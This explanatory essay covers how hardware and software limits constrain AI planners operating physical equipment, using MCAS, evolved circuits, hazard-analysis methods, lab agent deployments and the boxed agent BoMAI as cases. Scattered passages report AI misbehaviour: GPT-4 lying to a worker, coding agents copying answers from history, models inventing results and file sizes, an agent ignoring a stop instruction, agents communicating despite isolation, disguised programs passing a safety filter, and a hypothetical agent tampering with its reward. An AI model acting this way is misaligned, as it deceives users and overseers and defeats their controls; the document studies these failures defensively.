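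The voltage on a power grid rises and falls many times a second, and a connected generator turns in step with it. If the two are out of step when the breaker closes and connects them, the grid pulls the heavy rotor into step almost at once, which strains the shaft and windings.

A breaker accepts only two commands, open and close. A power company needs both, so it would be hard to remove either, and neither has a magnitude to limit. Protection therefore has to depend on when the commands are carried out. For example, an interlock near the generator can stop the breaker from closing unless the two sides are in step.

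Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) argues that people wrongly remember Aurora as a demonstration of malicious software. It attributes the weakness to the protective relays, which operate breakers when they detect a fault. If this is right, scanning the plant's computers for malicious code would do little to prevent such damage.

### The 737 MAX: commands that added up

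MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was part of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner's flight control software. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

That limit did not apply to the stabiliser's total movement. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), found that MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from whatever position it was already in. Pilots could also move the stabiliser with the electric trim switch, but releasing the switch after a correction of any length reset MCAS. If the sensor kept giving a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

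Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back by 2. After five rounds the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation, and each further round adds another half degree. The FAA found that several activations could move the stabiliser so far out of position that the crew could not compensate with the elevator, the movable surface they control by pushing or pulling the control column.

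On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that a repair company had miscalibrated an angle-of-attack sensor while refurbishing it. The error was 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*.

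The aircraft had behaved the same way a day earlier, with a different crew. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a 10-second nose-down movement followed by several more, each of which the crew countered. The captain then used two cutout switches that stop the electric trim. When the captain turned the trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the crew switched it off again. They landed safely, but AVweb says they did not report the fault and the next crew didn't know about it.

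On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. According to BEA, the French accident investigator, the left angle-of-attack sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The first activation of MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down, lasted 9 seconds. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four activations and says that opposing them became harder and eventually impossible. Ethiopia's final report blamed Boeing alone, and French and US investigators harshly criticised the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

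Boeing had considered an MCAS malfunction in its hazard assessment and rated it "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The official Indonesian report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), examines how Boeing reached that rating. According to findings reproduced by AirInsight, the simulator tests never included a movement of the full 2.5 degrees, and Boeing should have reconsidered the effects of a failure because repeated activations could move the stabiliser to its limit unless the crew trimmed back enough. Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

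Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) argues more bluntly that a malfunctioning system that can act repeatedly has, in effect, unlimited authority. The water tank without a drain had the same problem. A reachable-set calculation would have revealed the danger, but only if its model had included MCAS's ability to reset.

Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and can act only once each time they show the nose too high. It also now stops moving the stabiliser while the crew can still control the aircraft with the elevator. This limits the stabiliser's total movement, which the old limit did not. A simple mechanical stop would have been a poor substitute, because the safe position depends on how the aircraft is flying and pilots need a wide range of trim in normal use.

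### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Engineers could have worked out the danger of Aurora and MCAS from the known effects of each command, but in two older experiments, automated searches found effects that the designers had not represented.

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip whose internal connections a computer could rearrange. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a block of 100 logic cells, without a clock or any outside component to measure time. Each cell responded in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times shorter than one cycle of the tones.

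A list of 1,800 ones and zeros set the function and connections of every cell. A genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, started with 50 random lists. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the output. It then made a new set of 50 by keeping the best list and combining and slightly altering others, favoring those with high scores. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit separated the tones without visible errors.

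Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed by holding the output of one cell after another constant and checking whether the circuit still performed. It needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so a diagram of the connections would show them as irrelevant, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

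The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows, the output was occasionally wrong.

Later accounts have made the result sound stranger than it was. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that chip. Thompson thought it might fail on another chip, but in the original paper he moved the circuits only to another part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 percent of its score there, another of the 50 circuits was almost perfect, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored full performance.

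*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Bird and Layzell used ten transistors joined by programmable switches, without the capacitors that normally provide the timing. The target was 25 kHz, and ten of the 20 runs succeeded.

Some other circuits scored well but produced no stable wave of their own. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, connected through a switch that was open and so should have had no effect. These circuits scored well because the scoring rule rewarded any output, even noise, to give the search a starting point, and sampled each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, during which a radio signal could look steady.

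In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged the oscilloscope used to watch them, because current had been reaching ground through it. A simulation worked once it included a resistor representing the oscilloscope, so a pathway can be easy to simulate once somebody knows about it.

Other oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. Reloading a circuit made it work again with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order, even though the final arrangement was the same in any order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the original order left behind some initial condition, such as an electrical charge.

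### Would a modern planner do the same?

These experiments are limited evidence about AI planners in factories, because both searches tested every candidate on real hardware. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 five-second tests, or two weeks of continuous testing, on a chip that no setting could damage. No operator would let a planner experiment like that on a chemical plant.

A planner that searches only inside a world model does not favour plans for effects that the model leaves out, but it could still trigger one by accident, as the ping sweep did when it moved the robot arm. If the planner learns from results on the real equipment, the risk is closer to that in Thompson's experiment, because an unmodelled effect that improves its score becomes more likely to appear in later plans. A planner that has learned physics from textbooks might also deliberately use stray radio waves, which a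 genetic algorithm could not do.

A short list of commands can still leave room for such discoveries, because the commands can be sent in many different sequences. A controller that can switch the compressor on or off once a second can send 2^3,600 different sequences in an hour, compared with 2^1,800 possible settings of Thompson's chip. Most of the compressor sequences have nearly the same effect, since a heavy motor and a tank of air respond slowly. This slow response makes the equipment easier to model than a fast electronic circuit, which a short list of commands would not do by itself.

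A planner that searches inside a model may rely on effects that don't exist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2018 experiment in which a program learned the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network's imitation of it. The program found a way of moving that made the monsters' fireballs vanish, but it worked only in the imitation, because it led to situations where the imitation's predictions were wrong. A proof based on that imitation would have relied on the same wrong predictions.

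The review includes several other cases of software using its environment in ways the designers had not intended. Programs playing hide-and-seek in a simulated room learned to push a ramp through a wall and to "surf" on a box. In a battle simulation based on the game StarCraft II, programs learned to leave the area they were supposed to control, which handed their units to the game's own, fairly competent program. Some of these tricks depended on faulty simulated physics, since a real wall would stop the ramp, though radio waves do pass through real walls.

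A human can also be an unmodelled pathway. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 chose on its own to lie to a hired worker, claiming to have poor eyesight, and persuaded the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. Dharna and colleagues stress that the researchers had suggested hiring somebody and operated the browser themselves.

*Maco-RL* (2026), a November paper on training AI agents, describes a more recent example. The agents had to repair faults in software. Some used a standard command for displaying past changes to find the official repair, then copied it. Others found finished code in leftover folders. Looking at past changes is harmless and often useful in normal programming, but here it let the agents score well without solving the problem. After seeing this, the researchers removed the history and spare copies that revealed the answers, and protected the files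 that tested the agents' work. Waiting for a fault to show itself is reasonable in a training exercise, but it would be a poor way to discover one in a chemical plant.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that ordinary constraints become less reliable as AI systems become more capable. The cases support some caution, but the researchers chose them because they were surprising, so they can't show how often such behaviour occurs. Most also took place in software, so they are stronger evidence that designers overlook things than that a planner could defeat a relief valve.

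### An analysis of aircraft brakes

Engineers use STPA to try to find dangerous commands before they cause an accident. The STPA handbook demonstrates the method on an aircraft's wheel brakes, which an electronic control unit can apply automatically after landing.

The engineers first list the hazards. For example, the aircraft might not slow down enough after landing, or it might slow down during takeoff after reaching V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the takeoff.

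Next, the engineers draw a diagram of who controls what. The crew send commands to the control unit, and the control unit sends commands to the brakes. Other arrows show information coming back, such as wheel speed. The engineers work out what information each controller needs. To brake automatically after landing, for example, the control unit needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, and the handbook suggests getting it from switches that detect weight on the wheels.

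The engineers then take each command and go through the four ways in which it could be unsafe. They turn each answer into a rule:

| Type of problem | Unsafe behaviour of the automatic brakes | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | They do not brake after landing, although the crew have armed them | Brake after landing when armed |
| Given when harmful | They brake during a normal takeoff | Never brake during a normal takeoff |
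| Wrong time | They start too long after touchdown | Start within a set time |
| Wrong duration | They stop before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Continue down to that speed |

A command to brake too weakly, or harder on one side than the other, counts as a command that is harmful when given. A cap on braking force would not prevent either.

Finally, the engineers look for causes. The control unit might lose power, or take too long to process the landing signal. It might operate as if an earlier brake command had worked and the aircraft was already slowing down. The weight switches might give a false or late signal, as in effect happened at Warsaw. The engineers also ask whether an attacker could introduce each fault, and whether the brakes might fail to carry out a correct command.

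The handbook tells engineers to keep an unsafe command on the list even if a backup exists, and not to assume that the pilots will react in time. Both instructions would have been useful for MCAS. The method also covers repeated activations, because the situation that makes a command unsafe can include earlier commands. An engineer could have written "MCAS pushes the nose down when it has already done so" and asked what might cause that. It is harder to say whether anyone would have thought of it before the accidents.

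STPA can miss effects that travel through physical space. According to the handbook, its diagrams do not usually show which parts are close together or how a fire might spread. A diagram would have no arrow between the neighbouring cells in Thompson's chip, or between the workshop's air tank and a fire beside it.

### HAZOP and cyber-informed engineering

Chemical companies have long used HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team goes through drawings of the plant's pipes and vessels one section at a time. For each section, they combine a quantity, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", to describe a deviation. They then ask what could cause it and what would happen next.

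When a HAZOP team examines the pipe into the compressor's tank, "more pressure" leads them to the relief valve, and "more temperature" might lead them to the fire. The guide words "as well as" prompt them to consider what the pipe could contain besides air. One answer is water, which leads them to the drain and, if they keep asking, to rust. The team therefore has a good chance of finding an effect that the proof about the tank left out. They are less likely to find one that a piping diagram doesn't show, such as a network scan that moves a robot arm, unless they also work through the control network.

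The US Department of Energy and the Idaho laboratory promote a third approach, cyber-informed engineering, which starts from the outcomes the owner cannot accept. Engineers assume that an attacker may gain control of the digital equipment, and look for changes to the plant that would still prevent those outcomes. For example, a separate device that blocks out-of-step connections might keep a generator's shaft from breaking, and a relief valve might keep the compressor's tank from bursting.

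Engineers who start from the bad result they want to prevent don't have to predict every sequence of commands, but they still have to know how the equipment can reach that result. If they assume that only too much pressure can burst a tank, they will overlook bursts caused by rust.

Engineers can also remove pathways instead of searching for them. Thompson points out that conventional designers divide a system into parts, restrict how those parts can affect each other, and then treat each part as a simple block. For example, digital circuits usually have a clock so that small differences in delay do not change the result. In larger equipment, shielding, separate power supplies and physical distance similarly limit how parts affect each other. These measures make a simple model of the equipment more accurate, but they require more parts than Thompson's circuit used and, as the soldering iron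 showed, they are not perfect.

### How many hazards do these methods miss?

Good figures on missed hazards are scarce, partly because nobody has a complete list to count against. Claims that one method is better often rest on its design. In a presentation on subsea equipment, for example, Kim says that STPA can "theoretically" cover more than HAZOP or failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail. Its wider scope includes software errors, unsafe decisions and poor coordination between controllers. But a method that can cover a kind of hazard won't necessarily find every example of it.

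Comparing how many hazards two methods find in the same design can also mislead. One team may write "too much pressure" as a single hazard while another lists five causes separately. A long list of minor problems may be less useful than a short one that includes the fault that would kill somebody.

The overlap between two lists is more informative. Suppose one team uses STPA and finds 40 hazards, another uses HAZOP and finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The STPA team found two-thirds of the hazards on the HAZOP list. If it found the same share of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The two teams found 50 between them, so both missed about 10.

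This estimate assumes that the teams miss hazards independently, which is too optimistic for the same reason that a second pressure switch helps less than expected. Both teams may have the same drawings, training and ideas about what the equipment does. A hazard that is hard for one team to imagine is probably hard for the other too, so more than 10 are probably still missing.

A stricter test would give analysts a design with a known fault, without telling them what the fault is, and see whether they find it. Even this test could cover only faults that somebody has already discovered. Bird and Layzell could probe their successful oscillators on the bench and replace the parts. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. They knew that the model was missing something, but still could not establish exactly how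 the circuits worked.

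## Which AI systems already operate equipment behind such limits?

AI systems already control data-centre cooling, laboratory instruments and some robots, but most of the limits on them are in software. Physical limits usually consist of leaving out a connection, so the AI cannot send commands to dangerous equipment. Few teams have published the results of deliberately attacking their own safeguards.

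| System | Physical limits and missing connections | Software limits | Published tests of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data-centre cooling, 2018 | None described | One set of constraints in the cloud and another on site | None described |
| Swiss fusion experiment, 2022 | One coil disconnected in one experiment | Limits learned in training | Only as part of normal experiments |
| Sputtering laboratory, 2026 | No way to command the vacuum system | Permission levels and interlocks in the control program | No deliberate attack |
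| Trapped-ion laboratory, 2026 | No connection to the oven | A filter that simulates each program first | 1,932 test programs |
| Motor control at Argonne, 2026 | None, since the motors existed only in simulation | Five checks on each command | 50 dangerous scenarios on each of four AI models |

### Cooling and fusion

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), operators found it too much work to apply the recommendations by hand, so the companies let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and sent its choice to the data centre. The control system there checked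 the choice against its own constraints before carrying it out.

The local check was the most useful safeguard, because a fault in the cloud could not disable it. If the AI broke a constraint, the equipment automatically went to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary control rules at any time. The companies also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, which made it safer but reduced the possible savings. Even so, energy savings rose from 12 to about 30 percent in nine months.

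One operator was amazed when the AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. The discovery was welcome, but the constraints had evidently allowed behaviour that an experienced operator did not expect. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, none of which is a hardware limit, though the chillers and pumps presumably had protective devices of their own.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot, electrically charged gas, called plasma, in a magnetic field. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained an AI controller in a simulator and then used it to run the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the AI after a fraction of a second. The AI then set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second, too fast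 for a person to approve each command.

During training, the simulation stopped and penalized the AI heavily whenever it exceeded a limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. The AI learned to stay within these limits, but this is a weaker safeguard than even a line of code that stops a motor at a fixed pressure, because training can't block a dangerous command that the AI chooses in an unfamiliar situation.

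In one experiment, researchers disconnected a coil because they did not need it. This was a hardware-enforced limit, since no command could then send current through the coil, although they did not do it for safety.

### Making mirrors in a vacuum chamber

Sputtering coats an object with atoms that a plasma has knocked off a block of material. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent based on a large language model, at first Claude Opus 5 and later Claude Fable 5.1, wrote the step-by-step recipes for a sputtering machine. The recipes were for mirrors made of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick.

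A programmable logic controller runs the machine's vacuum system. The workstation that carries out the agent's recipes can read the vacuum system's state but can't command the system. This limit doesn't depend on the workstation's software, though it presumably depends on the logic controller's programming. The gas supply is less separate, because the workstation can reach it too.

The machine's control program enforced the other limits. It checked each command against the permissions of the agent's access key, which let the agent submit recipes but not operate devices directly. It also applied the same interlocks to the agent as to a person at the control panel. Some rules, including limits on how long a run could last and how quickly the power could rise, existed only in writing, and the operator had to apply them.

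The researchers also kept the agent from accessing the measurements that determined its score, which people entered by hand. This prevented the kind of cheating seen earlier in the software-repair agents.

The first two mirrors had layer pairs about 20 percent too thick, because carbon built up faster than expected from the laboratory's records. After receiving X-ray measurements of both mirrors, the agent corrected its recipe. The next mirror was 2.26 percent off target and the last was 0.79 percent off, both within the researchers' 3 percent tolerance.

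The faulty recipe had passed every safety check because the checks contained no model of how the layers grow. In another run, the operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine completed the whole recipe on an empty holder. Neither mistake was dangerous, but a check that allows any valid recipe would stop a harmful one only if it broke a written rule.

### Sixteen defects

Penkov and colleagues found 16 defects while running the system. Seven were in the control program and its settings, two in the software that connected the agent to it, and seven in the records and the software that ran the agent. Some of them affected what would happen after a fault:

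- **A pause was not a safe state.** When a fault paused a recipe, the machine closed no valves and left the gas flowing, because nobody had defined what it should do while waiting.
- **A reading was out of date.** The agent could not tell that the plasma had failed to start, because the power supply's reading had not been refreshed.
- **The recipe checker missed errors.** It did not check the names of settings, so a wrong name caused a failure only once the machine was running.

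The researchers also warn about stopping the machine. The software replies to a stop command almost immediately, but the full shutdown takes about 30 seconds, and it can stall if a message box on the operator's screen is waiting for a person to close it. An agent therefore can't treat the reply as proof that the machine is safe.

Penkov and colleagues attribute none of the 16 defects to the agent, but its reports contained errors. When the machine rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, the agent also kept checking for remote mode instead of stopping as instructed. This is a small example of an enforced limit holding when an agent ignored a written instruction.

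The researchers acknowledge that nobody deliberately attacked the safety layer. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software. The long list of defects makes the account more believable, but an independent test would be better evidence. The number of runs was also small. Five multilayer runs reached the last step without an alarm, but there would be a 59 percent chance of that even if one run in ten normally caused an alarm.

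### Testing a filter with hostile programs

Researchers at Duke University trap ions (electrically charged atoms) and control them with lasers. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 write its own programs for this equipment. The agent developed a series of five calibration procedures and needed advice on only one.

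A software filter stands between the agent and the equipment:

1. It scans the program's text for forbidden instructions.
2. It runs the program on simulated equipment and records every operation.
3. It compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that device, such as a maximum voltage.
4. If everything is within the limits, it issues a permission that works once, for that program only. Otherwise it blocks the program or refers it to a person.

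The simulation follows only one possible course of events, so the filter is meant to reject programs whose next action depends on the result of a measurement. With two possible results each, 20 such measurements give more than a million possible courses. Rejecting these programs did not affect the agent's calibrations, but it rules out experiments that need to react to a measurement within a fraction of a second.

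The laboratory uses two methods to keep the agent away from its most dangerous equipment. The filter blocks any program that operates the oxygen supply, which has a high-voltage line and a gas valve. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has its own power supply, and the agent has no connection to it. A flaw in the filter could let the agent operate the oxygen supply but not the oven. The agent could operate the oven only if somebody connected it later, perhaps to save the operators some work.

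The team tested the filter on a second system at the University of Maryland, using the real control hardware but no trapped ions. Of the 1,932 test programs, 631 were ordinary calibrations, and the filter approved all of them. It rejected every straightforward attempt to exceed a limit, but it approved some disguised programs that it should have stopped, and others that did things it was not designed to check.

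Wang and colleagues describe many of these approvals as a deliberate division of responsibility, since operators are supposed to set the limits. That is a fair definition of the filter's job, but it doesn't make the equipment any safer if an operator forgets a limit. For example, limiting the power of each of several laser channels does not limit their combined power in a shared beam, so the operator has to add a separate limit for that. The original limit on the 737 MAX's MCAS software had a similar gap.

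The tests were still worthwhile because they gave the team a list of gaps to close. Without them, the team would have known only that the filter worked for ordinary programs. But the researchers predicted each test program's result in advance, so they probably explored mostly the weaknesses they could already imagine. They designed the filter for an agent that makes mistakes and don't claim it would stop a determined attacker. During the initial deployment, they also kept a way to run programs without the filter, like the bypasses on factory machines.

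### Treating an agent as a fallible operator

Scientists at the Advanced Photon Source, which produces intense X-rays for experiments at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, have begun using AI agents to run instruments. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise treating an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety controller. They say written instructions can describe a limit, but they do not rely on the model to interpret or follow them correctly.

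They recommend enforcing limits on movement, speed and radiation exposure in firmware or the instrument's control system wherever possible. Otherwise, ordinary program code should check each command before it reaches the hardware. The existing machine protection and the human operator should always be able to overrule the agent.

Du and colleagues also suggest a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent could only read data through it, and staff would open particular channels for commands when a task required them. This resembles a data diode with a few exceptions, and changing the agent's code could not remove the restriction. But the gateway is software, so someone who can change its settings can open more channels.

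Their advice also covers conflicts between legitimate users. A scientist and an agent could each send a reasonable command to the same motor, and the two commands together could be dangerous. The control system should therefore let only one of them command an instrument at a time. A lock in the agent's software would not be enough, because the scientist may be using a different program.

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from another Argonne team, compared written instructions with checks in code. Four AI models controlling simulated motors each faced 50 dangerous scenarios, such as a request to move a motor beyond its range. When the only safeguard was a set of safety rules in the model's prompt, 15 of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command, and nine of those were very large single movements. When the software also checked the position, limit switches, size of movement,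 speed and duration, no unsafe command got through.

This is good evidence against relying on instructions alone. The result of zero is less informative than it looks, because all 200 trials ran the same five checks and would not reveal a limit set too high. One check reads the limit switches at the ends of a motor's travel. Wiring those switches to cut the motor's power would protect the equipment even if the checking software failed.

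Tripathi and colleagues also found that models sometimes reported results from analyses that had never run. In one case, a model produced a full comparison of two calibrations, including the sizes of files that did not exist. The team's software now blocks such results unless the corresponding command ran. Without such a check, an operator relying on the agent's account might approve a dangerous action based on an invented measurement.

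### Radios, microscopes and robots

*LoopHIL* (2026) describes a test bench where AI agents build radio links on real equipment. An agent can break the law by transmitting outside the permitted limits, even if it damages nothing. Code between the agent and the instruments enforces these limits, whatever the agent decides.

Software like this can check that a command's values are within range, but a command within range can still be unsafe. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) makes this point about a system for controlling a microscope. The work provides only the range check. It treats hardware interlocks, operator approval and the laboratory's own rules as further layers of protection. Its examples of interlocks include switches that stop the microscope's stage at the end of its travel.

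*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets AI agents control more than 19 types of robot, some of them simulated. The software checks commands before they reach the robot and monitors its connection to the robot. According to the paper, developers who use the most common robot software usually handle safety separately, often with an emergency stop. An emergency stop is not enough for a robot that has to balance, as Agility's early Digit showed.

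### Advice for power plants and factories

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) is voluntary advice for owners of critical infrastructure, published by nine security agencies from seven countries. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is much more cautious than the laboratories' current practice.

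The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, with no permanent connection from the AI back into the plant. For data that goes to a business network, they recommend one-way transfer. The AI might then predict, for example, that a generator needs maintenance and leave the decision to the plant's engineers. The data diode on the workshop's compressor would also let data out but not in.

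They also recommend limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person involved, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices it. If the AI fails or performs badly, the plant should go back to ordinary automation or manual control. Google's cooling system had this kind of fallback in 2018, but its operators did not approve each command.

Manual control is a useful fallback only if the staff can still do it. The agencies warn that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors or their own senses.

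CISA and its partners are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment because these models can produce plausible but false information. They do not object to all AI in control equipment, and note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models to detect faults or keep a machine in a known safe state.

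The advice is compatible with an agent like the one in the sputtering laboratory, which wrote recipes while safety still depended on interlocks and people. It would be harder to reconcile with an agent that could change the interlocks.

### Would these limits stop a planner that looks for gaps?

Most of these teams were preparing for an agent that makes mistakes, such as requesting too high a voltage, which a simple check can block. An agent looking for gaps in the checks could try something else after each refusal. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the agent would have a 63 percent chance of getting through within a thousand attempts.

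METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A laboratory that relies on the absence of a connection therefore needs to check that none exists.

The trapped-ion tests are the best evidence here on deliberate evasion, and they revealed gaps in a carefully designed filter. They tested how the filter responded to programs, but not whether permitted operations could have unexpected physical effects. The filter could not have recognised a harmful effect of that kind because it does not model how the lasers affect the atoms.

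The oven in the trapped-ion laboratory is better protected than the equipment behind the filter, because the agent has no connection to the oven and a cleverer program would not create one. The agent could still try to persuade a person to turn the oven on, and the laboratory would then be relying on that person to recognise a bad reason.

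## What could hardware limits add to a proof that an AI planner is safe?

A safety proof shows that a plan does no harm if certain assumptions hold. Hardware limits can make some of those assumptions true and reduce the damage when others are false.

The proof that the compressor's tank never exceeds 10 bar depends mainly on two assumptions, that the world model is right, so the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a second, and that the planner affects the tank only through the on and off commands in the model. If the planner emailed a contractor to ask for a different switch setting, it would break the second assumption without sending a forbidden command. The proof also assumes that the gauge and the checking program work, and that 10 bar is the right limit.

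| Hardware limit | How it helps the proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data diode or missing connection | Removes network routes that the model leaves out | Other cables, radio links and people |
| Weaker motor or narrower pipe | Keeps the filling rate within the model's range | Side effects of permitted commands |
| Interlock with its own sensor | Blocks an action when a condition the model relies on does not hold | Anything the sensor does not measure |
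| Relief valve | Limits the pressure even if the model is wrong | A tank that has become weaker |

A physical backup can greatly reduce the harm from errors in the model, though it can't show that the engineers chose the right specification. If the chance of a model error is one in a million each second, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a 55 percent guarantee of safety over a week. If a relief valve or interlock prevented harm in 90 percent of those errors, the guarantee would rise to 94 percent. But to justify the 90 percent figure, an engineer has to know what kinds of error to expect, and unforeseen errors are the hardest to count.

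### A proof about the software around the AI

Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow proof uses a method they call containment verification. It proves that the program between an AI and the outside world follows a policy even if the AI, like the worst-case controller in the actuator calculations, can choose any permitted action at any time.

The method uses two descriptions of the program. The abstract one states briefly what the program may do, and the concrete one describes how it operates. At each step the AI chooses an action, and the program changes its state and emits an event, such as reading a file. If the program refuses the action, the event has no effect. A computer then checks four things:

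1. The abstract description follows the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The two descriptions start in matching states.
3. For every step the concrete description can take, the abstract one has a matching step with the same action.
4. Whenever the abstract step follows the policy, the matching concrete step does too.

The main theorem follows by induction. The starting states match, and each step leads to another matching pair. Every abstract step follows the policy, so every concrete step does too.

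If the workshop used this method for its compressor, the policy might be that the program starts the motor only if the last pressure reading was 9.9 bar or less. The theorem would guarantee that the program follows this policy with any planner, but not that the tank stays below 10 bar, which also depends on how fast the tank fills and whether the gauge is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that without a world model, a proof can cover only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause.

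Containment verification is a software result. In the PocketFlow proof, the AI could take four types of action. Moon and Varshney's policy let it read files only in its own workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take a limited number of steps. The work involved no physical equipment, and the guarantee does not cover hardware faults, timing effects or side channels (unintended ways for a computer to leak information).

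To apply the theorem to a running system, Moon and Varshney must assume effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the verified program. An open network connection or a flaw in the operating system could make this assumption false. They recommend adding a sandbox, software that isolates one program from the rest of the computer.

Hardware could support the same assumption. Suppose the AI runs on a computer with no network adapter or radio, and one cable connects it to a second computer that runs the verified program. Even if the AI exploited a flaw in the first computer's operating system, it would have no network route except that cable. The owner would still have to trust the second computer and make sure nobody plugged in another cable.

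Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed system could still fail. The program might not match its abstract description, an effect might bypass the program, or the policy might not express what people intended. The proof tool should catch a mismatch, and physical separation makes a bypass less likely. Neither corrects a bad policy, although a relief valve might limit the damage.

### An agent in a sealed room

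*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). A locked door is part of the argument that the agent is safe. BoMAI learns by reinforcement, so it tries to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. A very capable agent of this kind might try to seize control of whatever produces the reward, and of anyone who could interfere.

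BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. BoMAI chooses actions to maximize only the current episode's reward. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then that reward is fixed, so gaining power in the outside world can't increase it.

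However, the agent has to learn this from experience, and it might learn that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory finally holds, rather than the number the operator enters. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit everything the agent has seen. An agent that settled on the first could try to trick the operator into having someone alter the memory after the episode.

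Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour world models that use little memory. Each model starts with a weight proportional to *β*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is the number of memory cells it uses during an episode and *β* is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand when *β* is 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion when *β* is 0.1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need extra cells, so a small *β* greatly reduces its starting weight.

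The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The truth is on the list.** The agent's possible world models include the true one, and its possible descriptions of a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, include the true one too.
- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could raise its reward through the outside world uses more memory than the true model.
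- **The room and computer work.** No information leaves while the door is closed, and nobody tampers with the computer.

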